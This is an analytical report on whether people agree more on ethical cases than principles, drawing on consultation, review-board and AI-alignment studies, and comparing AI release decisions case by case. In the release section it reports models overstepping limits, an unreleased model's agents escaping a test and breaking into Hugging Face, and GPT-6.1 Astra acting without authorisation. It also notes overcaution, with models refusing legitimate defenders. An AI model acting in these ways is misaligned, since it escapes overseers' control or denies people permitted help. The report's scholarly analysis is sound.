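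## Whether people agree more on cases than on principles

Toulmin's account of the National Commission suggests a testable hypothesis, that people agree more often about particular cases than about general principles. Testing it requires measuring agreement on both, because people who often agree about cases may agree about principles just as often.

People can also agree on how cases rank but disagree about what to do. Two members of a review board may both think that a spinal tap is riskier for a child than a blood test, while one would approve both procedures and the other neither.

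### Hospitals and review boards

Casuists can find some support in hospital ethics consultations, in which advisers help doctors, nurses and relatives decide how to treat a patient. *Clinical Ethics Consultation in Neurology* covers 27 consultations, and in 21 of them all the parties agreed on a recommendation. They agreed to start or continue a treatment in 13 cases and to limit it in seven. In the remaining case, they agreed on what each of several prognoses would mean for the patient's treatment.

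That is a high rate for decisions about life and death, but the parties had met to reach a decision and could talk until they did. Some recommendations to treat came with a time limit or a plan to reconsider. A daughter who hopes for a recovery and a doctor who expects none can both accept another two weeks of treatment, so part of this consensus may be what Benjamin calls compromise. The figures also don't show how many parties would have given the same answer alone.

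Research ethics boards usually make decisions independently, and they can disagree widely. In 2006, Lee Green, a family physician, and colleagues reported submitting one observational study, which tested no treatment, for approval at 43 clinics run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. One site exempted the study from review, ten gave it a quick review, 31 required a full review, and one rejected it as too risky.

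Two years earlier, Seema Shah and colleagues had telephoned 188 chairs of review boards and asked them to classify particular procedures in research on children. American regulations had by then adopted the Commission's categories of "minimal risk" and a "minor increase over minimal risk". For a single blood draw, 81 per cent of the chairs chose minimal risk. For an allergy skin test, 23 per cent chose minimal risk, 43 per cent a minor increase, and 27 per cent more than a minor increase. Robert Cooke had warned his fellow commissioners to expect such differences.

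This is nearly the opposite of what Toulmin described. The chairs all worked under the same written standard and disagreed about what it implied for a skin test. But they largely agreed about the blood draw, which the Commission had given as an example of minimal risk. Jonsen expected agreement to decline as cases get further from a paradigm case, and the survey results fit that pattern. Casuists could also object that the chairs had no full protocol to read or colleagues to argue with.

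### Dilemmas in many countries

The largest studies of moral judgments about cases come from the Moral Machine, a website built by Edmond Awad and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Visitors see a self-driving car whose brakes have failed and choose which of two groups it will kill. The groups vary in size, age, sex and several other respects. In 2018 Awad's team reported on almost 40 million decisions by people in 233 countries and territories.

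People's strongest preferences were to spare humans over animals, larger groups over smaller ones, and the young over the old. The preference for the young was noticeably weaker in a cluster of mostly Asian countries. The visitors had chosen to take part, and many were young men, so they don't represent their countries. They also had to pick one of the two groups and could not say that the car should ignore people's ages.

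The preference for the young conflicts with a principle set out in 2017 by an ethics commission appointed by the German government, that cars should not be programmed to choose between victims by age or other personal features. Many of the people who spared the child over the pensioner might still have endorsed that principle if asked. It is impossible to tell from the website's data, because the site asked people only about cases.

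In 2020 Awad's team published the answers of 70,000 people in 42 countries to three versions of the trolley problem. In each version, a runaway trolley will kill five workers unless somebody sacrifices one man:

- by pulling a switch that sends the trolley down a side track, where he is standing;
- by sending it down a side track that loops back to the five, so that only hitting him stops it;
- by pushing him off a footbridge into its path.

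On average across the countries, 81 per cent of people accepted the sacrifice in the first version, 72 per cent in the second and 51 per cent in the third. The order was the same in every country.

People agreed fairly broadly on whether to pull the switch. In the footbridge case, they divided almost equally over whether to push the man, but on the whole they agreed that pushing him is harder to justify than pulling a switch. This ranking comes from the totals, so some individuals may have ranked the cases differently.

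An agreed ranking is still useful. If a group agrees that pushing the man is worse than pulling the switch, and it forbids pulling the switch, it must also forbid pushing the man, as in Horty's result model. But the ranking doesn't settle whether to pull the switch. Similarly, two people who agree that one AI system is more dangerous than another may disagree about whether to release either one.

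### Asking the public about AI

AI companies have asked the public about principles and about cases, but in separate exercises. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly by Constitutional AI, in which a model compares possible answers against a written list of principles, its "constitution", and the developer uses those comparisons for further training. Anthropic's staff had written the existing list, but in a 2023 experiment, a thousand people proposed and voted on principles through Polis, an online platform for group discussion.

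As Caputo recounts, the result was a list of 75 principles, about half of which overlapped with Anthropic's. The public's list emphasised objectivity, impartiality and accessibility more, and tended to require good behaviour rather than forbid bad behaviour. A model trained on it did about as well on standard tests as one trained on Anthropic's list, and showed less bias.

Polis groups voters by how they voted, and two groups disagreed strongly about whether AI should put the needs of marginalised communities first. They also disagreed about whether the common good should come before individual preferences. Caputo objects that the majority's choices would govern the model's behaviour towards everyone, including people who voted against those choices.

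In 2025 OpenAI surveyed public opinion on cases by asking more than a thousand people from several countries to rank alternative answers to particular prompts and explain their choices. It compared the rankings with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI reported that people mostly agreed with the document, and it changed some passages where they did not.

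This looks more like casuistry, but OpenAI was measuring the public's agreement with the company, not people's agreement with one another. The two exercises also can't be compared directly, because they involved different people and because voting for a statement is a different task from ranking four or five answers. A statement can also attract votes because it is vague. In his earlier paper on legal theory and AI, Caputo warned that groups that deliberate only about principles will probably settle on good-sounding concepts without a clear sense of what they mean.

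A vague principle can still be useful in training a model. Caputo describes an experiment in which researchers at Anthropic replaced the detailed list of principles with one instruction, roughly to do what is good for humanity. The resulting model was better at detecting harmful answers than a model trained on human ratings, although more specific principles gave the researchers more control over particular kinds of behaviour. The researchers saw a potentially huge problem, because the AI system has to decide what "good for humanity" means, and its interpretation depends on the text it learned from. Even if everyone voted for that principle, the vote wouldn't determine what the model will do.

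### Building a collection of cases

A group at the University of Washington, with funding from OpenAI, proposed collecting cases to supplement written principles. *Case Repositories* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes how to build such a collection and illustrates it with requests for legal advice.

They start with "seed" cases, which are questions a person might ask an AI system. They gathered 33 for legal advice, many from a Reddit forum where people ask about their legal problems. In one, the owner of a mobile game company with millions of American users asks what the company's legal strategy should be. The games are free, but the company sells in-game extras, shows advertisements, and sells user data.

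Next, experts say what matters in each case. In August 2023 the researchers held six online workshops with a total of 20 participants, mostly American and British lawyers. They showed the lawyers each question with five possible kinds of answer:

- a warning that the question may break the AI system's rules;
- a refusal, with advice to see a professional;
- general advice without specific facts;
- a detailed answer that cites particular laws;
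- a request for more information.

The lawyers discussed which kinds of answer were appropriate and what their choice depended on. For the game company, they wanted to know where it operated, what data it collected, whether any users were children, what its terms of service said, and whether its advertisers also collected data. The researchers call these factors the "dimensions" of the case.

The language model GPT-4 then writes variants of the seed case that differ along one dimension. When the dimension was advertisers' data collection, it wrote one version in which the advertisers collect nothing, one in which they collect data but keep it to themselves, and one in which they share it with the company. This resembles Jonsen's taxonomy, with GPT-4 writing the cases that fall between the clear ones.

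Finally, members of the public rate each of the five answers to a case on a scale of one to five for how appropriate it is, how likely it is to harm them, and how likely it is to harm others who ask the same question. They can also rewrite cases that make no sense or leave out something important. An AI system could then consult the rated cases as precedents when somebody asks a new question. Because the collection stays outside the model, a developer could use it with a different model, and different communities could keep different ratings.

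Only the last stage could measure agreement among the public, and the collected cases would be a poor sample. Feng and colleagues suggest that a case makes a weak precedent if people don't care much about the outcome or if it is too ambiguous to judge. Leaving out such cases makes sense for guiding a machine, but the remaining cases would probably overstate how often people agree, because people are most likely to disagree about ambiguous cases.

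### What precedents added

Two members of the same group, Chen and Zhang, have since tested whether past cases guide decisions better than written rules. Their study, *Case Law Grounding* (2025, first circulated in 2023), used two tasks. In one, 35 members of three Reddit communities decided whether to keep or remove comments posted in those communities. In the other, 60 people from a survey platform rated the toxicity of social media posts from one to five. They formed two groups, people who had been targets of toxic posts and people who had only seen them.

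Some participants worked from rules. They read the community's guidelines or the instructions for rating toxicity, ticked any that applied, and made a decision. Others worked from precedents. For each new comment, a program found the 15 past cases closest in meaning, and the participant marked each one as a precedent or as not applicable. The decisions in the chosen precedents then determined the answer. The researchers also had language models do both versions of the task.

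An answer counted as correct if it matched the group's own recorded decision about that comment. The table shows how many percentage points more accurate the answers were with precedents than with rules.

| Group | People | Language models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Toxicity: had seen toxic posts but not been a target | 16.7 | 23.6 |
| Toxicity: had seen toxic posts and been a target | 19.1 | 20.8 |
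| Reddit: Coronavirus | 23.3 | 23.9 |
| Reddit: Games | 16.0 | 32.9 |
| Reddit: AmItheAsshole | 3.3 (not significant) | 10.6 (not significant) |

In the last of these communities, people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Chen and Zhang suggest that precedents helped less there because the moderators are lenient even about doubtful posts.

These gains are large, but the evidence is stronger for language models than for people. When a study makes several comparisons, one may look significant by chance, so statisticians often use a stricter threshold. With five comparisons, a common correction lowers the threshold from 0.05 to 0.01. Three of the four significant results for language models meet the stricter threshold, but at most one of the four for people does.

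After marking the precedents, participants also gave their own decision, which didn't have to follow the cases they had chosen. These free decisions matter more for casuistry. In the four groups where precedents had helped, they were not significantly better than decisions made from rules. AmItheAsshole was again the exception, with free decisions 20 points better. In most groups, then, studying similar cases did not reliably bring people's own judgments closer to the community's, and the clear gains came from making the earlier decisions binding.

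This supports precedent more than it supports Toulmin. His commissioners agreed when they compared cases, though nobody bound them to earlier answers, whereas Chen and Zhang's participants did better when the method made the final decision for them. The score also measures how well decisions match past ones, not whether participants agreed with each other or whether the past decisions were right. A community that had always unfairly removed newcomers' comments would get a high score for continuing to do so.

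The experiment showed that the number of precedents affected accuracy. With only one or three, accuracy was unpredictable. For some groups it levelled off at three or five, while for the Games community it was still improving at ten. A company that has made only a few decisions about releasing AI systems may therefore have too few precedents to rely on, however carefully it compares them.

### Who decides what matters in a case

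In the language-model version of the experiment, the researchers put the precedents in the model's instructions and did not retrain it. The group also intended to use cases in training, but according to Caputo, nobody had done so by the spring of 2024, when he wrote most of *Alignment as Jurisprudence*. He has since begun working with the group. Developers have continued to combine rules with cases, and OpenAI's Model Spec illustrates many of its rules with sample prompts and examples of good and bad answers.

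Caputo sees an advantage in giving models cases. If a developer only tells a model to be fair, the model applies whatever meaning of "fair" it learned in its original training. If the developer also supplies a range of fair decisions, the model can look for what they have in common, and people who know the examples have a better chance of predicting what it will do.

His main criticism is that in the University of Washington's method, experts choose the dimensions along which the cases vary before the public sees them. In the example of the game company, the lawyers considered privacy law and the age of users. A parent might care more about whether the game pressures children into buying things. If no lawyer mentions that, GPT-4 will not write variants about it, and the ratings will not show how much it matters to anyone.

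Letting the public rewrite cases partly answers this criticism, because the parent could add the sales tactics. But most of the cases would still come from the experts' dimensions, and a worker paid to rate answers has little reason to question what a case leaves out.

Caputo would remove the experts from this stage and return to his earlier proposal, in which a language model generates cases from principles that members of the public have chosen. He also wants the public to discuss which similarities between cases should count, just as a legislature can pass a law to correct how courts have extended their earlier decisions.

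This would let a wider range of people decide what matters, but it would also make the method depend more on principles, and the public might find it harder to agree about which similarities count than about the cases themselves. As a compromise, researchers could keep the expert workshops and hold similar ones with people affected by the decisions, such as parents and players. They could then check how much the two sets of dimensions overlap.

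### Reasons behind the answers

Toulmin's claim is about people's reasons as well as their answers, and a list of principles may leave out the reasons people use. For *From Values to Frameworks*, Roberts and Zarrin (2025) interviewed 11 people who develop, market or sell AI agents, which are systems that pursue goals with little supervision. In each half-hour interview, the interviewer presented three situations that became harder in stages.

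In one case, a company tells an agent to make as many sales as possible, and the agent uses aggressive but legal tactics that lead to many complaints. In another, an agent that assigns jobs to repair workers turns out to favour men, younger people and people without children. In the third, an agent moves a customer's orders to suppliers with lower emissions, which raises the customer's costs.

Most people reasoned from legal standards, company policy or ordinary business practice. The interviewers had expected them to weigh values from a list of twelve, such as privacy, fairness and safety, but they rarely did. Roberts and Zarrin sorted the answers into three approaches, which centred on the customer, on the design of the system, or on ethics. A software engineer who took the customer-centred approach compared agents to OneNote, Microsoft's note-taking program, and asked whether it would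 be OneNote's fault if he used it to plan a robbery. A product manager who took the ethics-centred approach said that something "doesn't need to be illegal to be wrong". Most people kept to one main approach throughout.

Eleven people are too few to represent the industry, and sorting their answers took considerable interpretation. The interviews also show what kinds of reasons people gave, but not how often they recommended the same action. Still, they suggest that a survey of values could miss an important kind of agreement. The engineer and the product manager might both want to restrict the sales agent, even though the engineer's reason is that a customer asked for it and the product manager's is that the tactics were wrong.

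In *Deliberative Dynamics and Value Alignment in LLM Debates*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) compared language models' answers with their reasons. They collected 3,272 posts from AmItheAsshole and kept the 1,000 that had divided human commenters most. Pairs of models then judged who was at fault, using GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which newer models have since replaced. GPT-4.1 and Claude immediately gave the same verdict in 66.1 per cent of cases, while the other two pairs did so in about 53 per cent.

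Much of the agreement in those figures could come from a general tendency to be lenient rather than from a shared view of particular quarrels. In the first pairing, GPT-4.1 initially cleared the person who wrote the post 78.8 per cent of the time and Claude 55.6 per cent. Two judges who cleared people at those rates without reading the posts would both clear the same person about 44 per cent of the time, since 0.788 × 0.556 is roughly 0.44.

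When a pair disagreed, each model read the other's explanation and answered again, for up to four rounds. This resolved most of the remaining disagreements, though sometimes only one model changed its verdict. In 1,000 discussions between GPT-4.1 and Gemini, GPT-4.1 changed its first verdict only six times, while Gemini changed its first verdict in 41.2 per cent of the discussions. Agreement reached this way should not be treated as two independent opinions.

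The researchers then had another model label each explanation with up to five values from a list of 48, such as personal autonomy or honest communication. They measured how similar two explanations were by dividing the number of values in both by the number in either. If one explanation appealed to autonomy and honesty and the other to honesty and empathy, the similarity would be one third. Explanations were more similar when the verdicts agreed than when they differed.

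Sunstein holds that people with quite different values can often reach the same verdict. The models' agreement seems to fit this account less well, because models that shared a verdict tended to share values too. This is weak evidence about people, however, because companies trained the models on much of the same text. A model may also write its explanation to suit a verdict it would have given anyway, much as Toulmin suspected the commissioners did when they appealed to principle.

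### The missing comparison

None of these studies had the same people judge both principles and matching cases, so none tests Toulmin's claim directly. A survey that Roberts and Zarrin build on came fairly close. In 2022 Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked AI practitioners, people who label data for AI companies, and members of the American public how important various values were. The researchers also described a film-streaming company that could improve its recommendations by collecting more sensitive data, and asked whether it should put performance or privacy first. But they compared the three groups' priorities and did not examine whether people agree more about privacy in general or about the streaming company.

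A direct test would be hard because the result depends on which cases and principles the researchers choose. Caputo discusses an example from legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. Nearly everyone would agree that the rule keeps out cars and motorcycles, but they might disagree about bicycles or a military truck that the town wants to mount as a memorial. A researcher who asked only about cars would find that people agree about cases, while one who asked only about bicycles and memorial trucks might not.

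Agreement on principles also depends on which principle is chosen. Almost everyone will accept that an AI system should be fair, but far fewer will accept that it should always put the needs of marginalised communities first. Comparing the first principle with a question about bicycles would show more agreement on principles, while comparing the second with a question about cars would show more agreement on cases.

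Researchers could reduce this problem by taking both the cases and the principles from real disputes. For the voice company, they might use every request its staff found difficult in a year and every rule someone seriously proposed for handling them. The same people would judge the requests and the rules, first alone and then again after discussion. Their answers about requests and rules should take the same form, since people agree by chance more often on a yes-or-no question than on a scale of one to five.

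A survey of hospital ethics consultants is a useful model for a new study. The researchers described seven patients in a persistent vegetative state, varying the patients' earlier instructions and their families' wishes, and asked the consultants what they would recommend. The new study could also ask whether a patient's instructions should outrank the family's wishes, and why. If consultants disagreed about that question but made the same recommendations, that would match what Toulmin thought he saw at the Commission. If they agreed about it but recommended different treatments, they would resemble the chairs who shared a definition of risk but disagreed about the skin test.

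For AI, it would make sense to study release decisions that developers have already faced, and to include employees of competing companies as participants. They would know the technical details, and their answers might show whether they can agree on a case when one of their firms stands to lose money.

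## AI release decisions compared case by case

Developers have already made several release decisions that a casuist can compare, much as the National Commission compared kinds of research on children. In five of them, the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic withheld or restricted a model because of what it could do.

### Five decisions

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a piece of writing for several convincing paragraphs. OpenAI feared that people would use it to produce fake news, impersonate others online and automate spam, so it let the public download only a small version. Larger versions followed in May and August, and the full model in November, when OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. It had called the staged release an experiment and hoped that other developers would use it as a case study.

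Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because it feared that attackers with such a tool could severely damage economies and public safety. In tests, the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of 7 April, reports thousands of serious flaws, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic gave access, for defensive use only, to 11 partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software.

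The public waited about two months for a Mythos-level model. On 2 June, Anthropic offered access to about 150 more organisations. Its announcement, *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), said that general release would need highly robust safeguards, which neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. A week later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to everyone. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes safeguards that stop ordinary users from hacking infrastructure or asking about sensitive biology. Existing partners received Claude Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted. Anthropic may have finished its safeguards that week, or it may have accepted weaker ones than it had described.

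OpenAI faced a similar choice in August, when it said it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had "critical" hacking abilities. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra did. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), this means that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September but kept the most advanced cyber functions for a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI designed its extra safety work to stop both malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model itself.

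OpenAI planned to extend the restricted functions to defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. The National CIO Review's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Reaches ‘Critical’ Cybersecurity Level* also reports that, in tests where people tried to get round the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of prohibited requests, compared with 59 per cent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still failed to refuse about one request in twelve.

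On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. According to Reuters' account of the story, the model had sometimes done things in internal tests that it was not authorised to do. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a roundup for software developers, lists a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, as released on 17 November. Customers therefore waited only a few weeks longer than planned for an upgrade. A proper comparison of the two decisions would require knowing whether OpenAI had corrected the fault in the newer model or had decided to tolerate more of it.

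The most recent decision became public on 30 November, when Anthropic's chief executive disclosed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect and block dangerous requests. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes his explanation that the classifiers "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. Amodei did not name a model or give a date for ending the pause.

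Some reports confused this hold with another measure. Johnson's article begins by describing a six-week delay to a model's release, but the six weeks apply to the start of training for a later model. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, distinguishes the two and adds that Anthropic limited its own staff's use of one model while it continued testing. Customers kept the access they already had. Anthropic had released its newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, three weeks before the essay.

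### The factors

The table sets out the features that seem to matter most.

| | GPT-2 | Mythos Preview | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Astra | Anthropic's held models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Date of decision | February 2019 | April 2026 | September 2026 | September 2026 | Disclosed November 2026 |
| Feared harm | Fake news, impersonation, spam | Hacking by outsiders | Hacking by outsiders or by the model itself | The model exceeding its permissions | Misuse by outsiders |
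| Public evidence of danger | Samples of convincing text | Real flaws, some since repaired | Results of OpenAI's tests | A press report of OpenAI's tests | Amodei's statement |
| Did the company think its safeguards good enough for general release? | It had none for a downloaded model | No | Yes, without the strongest cyber functions | Apparently not | No |
| Would early access help defenders? | Slightly | Greatly | Greatly | Not claimed | Not claimed |
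| Could the company withdraw the model later? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Who got access first | Everyone, to a small version | About 50 organisations | Customers, with the strongest cyber functions limited to testers | Nobody outside OpenAI, as far as is known | Nobody outside Anthropic, as far as is known |

Most of this information comes from the companies, which also chose what to publish. The Mythos column is the easiest to check, because maintainers of the affected software received reports of the flaws and repaired them. The last column is the hardest to check, because Anthropic hasn't said what the held models can do. Outsiders therefore can't judge whether its classifiers were inadequate for them.

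### Choosing a paradigm

GPT-2 is the oldest case, but it is a poor example of when to withhold a model. Many AI researchers thought at the time that OpenAI was exaggerating the danger, and the feared wave of misuse didn't happen. In *Claude Mythos*, the commentator thezvi now calls GPT-2 harmless, though he thinks the worry was reasonable when nobody knew what effects text like GPT-2's would have.

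Mythos Preview is the best candidate for a paradigm case. The danger was specific, the evidence was unusually concrete, and the restriction had an obvious use, since attackers can no longer exploit a flaw once defenders have repaired it. Some people disadvantaged by the decision also accepted it. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing*, the software developer Willison, who was not among the trusted partners, found the risks credible and called the extra time for trusted teams "a reasonable trade-off". Mythos is still a weaker paradigm than the Tuskegee study was for the National Commission, because one developer's opinion doesn't establish a consensus and the decision had critics.

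This case is also a paradigm for a fairly narrow judgment, that a developer should not offer a tool to everyone when it can break into most of the world's important software, its safeguards are weak, and the software's owners have had no time to fix the flaws. People can accept that and still object to a private company choosing who goes first. JPMorganChase was a launch partner and most hospitals were not, though a small hospital has as much reason to fear hackers as a large bank.

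Strong advises using paradigms with opposite answers. The full release of GPT-2 in November 2019 can serve as the settled case on the other side, because hardly anyone now thinks that OpenAI should have withheld the model permanently. The strength of the evidence and what a delay could achieve explain the different answers better than novelty or the company's worry about misuse, which were present in both cases. Defenders could spend the months after April repairing software, whereas delaying GPT-2 for a few more months would have done little to protect readers from fake news.

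GPT-6 Astra is closest to the Mythos paradigm. It raised the same fear, and the abilities behind that fear were also useful to vetted defenders. The main difference is that OpenAI restricted some of the model's functions and released the rest, while Anthropic at first restricted the whole model. Anthropic later adopted much the same arrangement as OpenAI. According to a statement in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, and only organisations with approved uses in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for the version with fewer safeguards.

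The models that Anthropic is holding back probably come next. As with Mythos, the stated reason is that the safeguards are not good enough for the models' abilities. But if these models are only slightly better than Fable 5.2, which is already on sale, the comparison with Mythos is much weaker. Anthropic could settle the question by describing the models' abilities in general terms.

OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 in February 2019 is a less similar case. It was also meant to keep a tool from people who would misuse it, but there was little evidence of serious harm. But OpenAI could not take the model back once people had downloaded it, which was a good reason for caution. That reason doesn't apply to the later models, because a developer that sells access to a model on its own computers can switch it off.

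GPT-6.1 Astra is the furthest from the paradigm, even though it is far more powerful than GPT-2. Restricting Mythos to honest users made sense because the danger came from dishonest ones. But if a model exceeds its permissions, an honest user may do harm without meaning to, so giving it only to vetted defenders solves much less of the problem. Someone who cares more about the size of a danger than its source could reasonably rank GPT-2 furthest instead.

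GPT-6.1 Astra is better compared with another OpenAI model. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) reports that an unreleased model played a key role and that OpenAI has since deactivated it. Few people would argue that OpenAI should have put that model on sale. Anthropic's caution with Mythos Preview is a milder example. In the model's system card, a report on its abilities and risks, Anthropic describes holding a 24-hour review before employees could use an early version widely, in case it damaged the company's internal systems. GPT-6.1 Astra lies somewhere between these two cases, and exactly where depends on how often it exceeded its permissions and what it did when it exceeded them.

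### When a rival releases more widely

The clearest counter-case came in August 2019, while OpenAI was still withholding the full GPT-2. Two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a copy of similar size that they had trained themselves. They argued that anyone with about $50,000 for computing could do the same, so OpenAI's restriction would not stop a determined group. OpenAI released its own version less than three months later. The copy shows that a restriction is less useful once others can easily reproduce the model, but not that OpenAI was wrong to withhold GPT-2 in February.

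Hacking has no equally clear counter-case, because no leading developer is known to have given the public a model of this class with its hacking abilities unrestricted. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within six to twelve months, and warned that those companies could release them without safeguards against misuse. OpenAI announced that Astra had reached its critical level in September and restricted the relevant functions.

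The November releases are the closest comparison. TecAdmin lists new flagship models from OpenAI and Google on 17 and 18 November, shortly before Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had held models back. But nobody outside Anthropic knows whether the released models match Anthropic's, and its rivals may have had better classifiers. The releases are therefore at most weak evidence that OpenAI and Google set a lower standard.

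Restrictions can also keep defenders from getting help, which a comparison of dangers can hide. In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders found that frontier models often refused to help them, and that OpenAI was offering vetted defenders a more permissive version of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model that refuses an attacker's request may also refuse a hospital's security team, because the two can ask for much the same thing. Developers that restrict a model without making an exception for vetted defenders would need a different justification from the one Anthropic gave in April.

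### Whether the companies followed earlier cases

OpenAI hoped in 2019 that GPT-2 would be a case study, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have cited it, or a rival's decision, as a reason for any of the later restrictions. Commentators made the comparison between GPT-2 and Mythos. Anthropic came nearest to treating a decision as a precedent when it wrote in June that it had learned a great deal from Project Glasswing about handling models that cross important thresholds. The choice of paradigm and the ordering above are therefore this report's analysis, not an account of how the companies reasoned.

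The two companies also imposed similar restrictions for different reasons. OpenAI followed a written rule in its Preparedness Framework, which requires stronger safeguards for models that reach a "critical" threshold for hacking. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of what it had found in testing. Its written policy on catastrophic risks did not require the restriction, according to a footnote in the system card, and its overall assessment under that policy was that catastrophic risks remained low.

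This looks a little like the situation of Toulmin's commissioners, who were surer of their judgment about a case than of any principle behind it. It also resembles the agreements Sunstein describes, except that OpenAI and Anthropic never made one. They acted alike, which gives neither a reason to feel bound if the other changes course.

Several things besides precedent could explain why Anthropic and OpenAI acted alike. The simplest is that they faced the same risk at nearly the same time. Two days after the Mythos announcement, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cited a source who said OpenAI was finalising a cybersecurity product for a small set of partners. A company can hardly plan such a product in two days, so OpenAI was probably not just copying Anthropic.

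Law and government pressure may explain some of the later decisions. Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) describes an American executive order, issued that month, under which developers could give the government confidential access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before showing them to other trusted partners. The scheme was voluntary and came too late to explain the Mythos decision, although Anthropic was already discussing the model with officials in April. After the June launch, the government went further and issued an export-control directive to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to a notice on Anthropic's website. Such an order gives the developer, and any competitor watching, a reason to be careful that has little to do with ethics.

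Customers and investors may also punish carelessness. *Too Much Order, Too Soon*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, argues that market discipline already shapes how AI companies behave, and mentions the limits Anthropic placed on a model before release. On this view, a company restricts a dangerous model much as an airline grounds a faulty aircraft, because a disaster would ruin its business.

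A less flattering explanation is that Anthropic wanted publicity. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post by a software developer, compares the dates of Anthropic's warnings with those of its product launches and share sale. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, and Amodei's essay appeared 11 days later. The blogger admits that he can't prove anyone timed the warnings. He also reports Amodei's claim that holding Mythos back from February to June probably lost Anthropic a significant part of a lead of several months over its rivals. If that is true, Anthropic gave up a lot for any publicity the restriction brought. Publicity seems to explain how the company announced its decisions better than why it made them, although restricting a product to a few customers may also attract buyers.

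Precedent would be easier to tell from these other causes if a company had to explain why it treated two similar models differently. Anthropic partly did this in June, when it presented the new safeguards as the reason it could sell Fable 5 after withholding Mythos Preview. Under such a requirement, OpenAI would have to explain why it released GPT-6.2 Astra after shelving GPT-6.1.

### Microsoft's Sensitive Uses process

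A company that makes one or two such decisions a year has little need for a system of precedents. Microsoft has run a standing review of individual cases since 2019, and it handles far more of them. Its employees must report a planned AI system to the company's Office of Responsible AI if somebody could foreseeably use or misuse it in a way that would:

- seriously affect a person's legal status or opportunities in life, such as getting a job or a loan;
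- risk significant physical or psychological injury;
- restrict or undermine a person's human rights.

A team called Sensitive Uses then examines the case and gives the project specific guidance and requirements. The triggers concern what a particular use could do to people, so the team doesn't need to find that a system is dangerous in general. According to Microsoft's 2024 transparency report, the team had received more than 900 submissions since 2019, about 300 of them in 2023. Nearly 70 per cent of the 2023 cases involved generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content. These figures don't measure how often the team makes a project change its plans.

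One of its cases is a real version of the voice company's problem. Microsoft's Custom Neural Voice makes a synthetic voice that sounds almost identical to a particular speaker. Businesses have used it to let cartoon characters or familiar figures from their advertisements answer customers aloud. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, explained in 2022 that a review, which included the Sensitive Uses process, had led the company to restrict which customers could use the service, tell them which uses were acceptable, and add technical checks to help ensure that the speaker had actively taken part.

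Crampton then wrote that Microsoft would build on what it had learned from this case and apply similar controls to facial recognition. This is a better example of reasoning from an earlier decision than any of the five cases from OpenAI and Anthropic. Both technologies let a customer use a person's voice or face against them. However, a speaker has to record samples and can give consent at the same time, while a camera can capture a stranger without their knowledge. Vetting the customer is therefore a more important safeguard for faces than for voices.

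Past decisions at Microsoft guide later ones at least sometimes, but the company doesn't appear to require reviewers to follow an earlier decision or to explain why they departed from it. Microsoft has described only a few of its cases in public, so outsiders can't check whether two product teams with similar proposals received similar answers, or whether a team with a more profitable product received a more lenient one.

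The reviewers also have the same employer as the teams they review, which is one of the weaknesses of the voice company's panel. An outside auditor could reduce that problem by comparing a sample of similar cases each year and asking the reviewers to explain any differences. Microsoft could also publish short summaries of its decisions that give the reasons but leave out customers' names. A smaller developer with a new voice product would then have some settled cases to start from, and could say where it thought Microsoft had gone wrong.

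## What keeps competing firms to an agreement

Microsoft's managers can make a product team follow a reviewer's decision. No one manages both OpenAI and Anthropic, so if they agreed to withhold a dangerous system, each would keep the agreement only as long as its leaders thought it worthwhile. Simple game theory models can show how their decision depends on what a company would gain by breaking the agreement, how soon its rival would notice, and how the rival would respond.

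### A single decision

Suppose Alder and Birch, the two invented AI companies, have each built a risky system and can hold it back or release it. The table shows what each earns, with Alder's payoff first. All the numbers in this example and its variations are made up for illustration.

| | Birch holds | Birch releases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alder holds | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Alder releases | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

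If both companies hold back their releases, they avoid an accident and keep the public's trust. If both release, they split the market and share the danger. If only one releases, it takes the other's customers.

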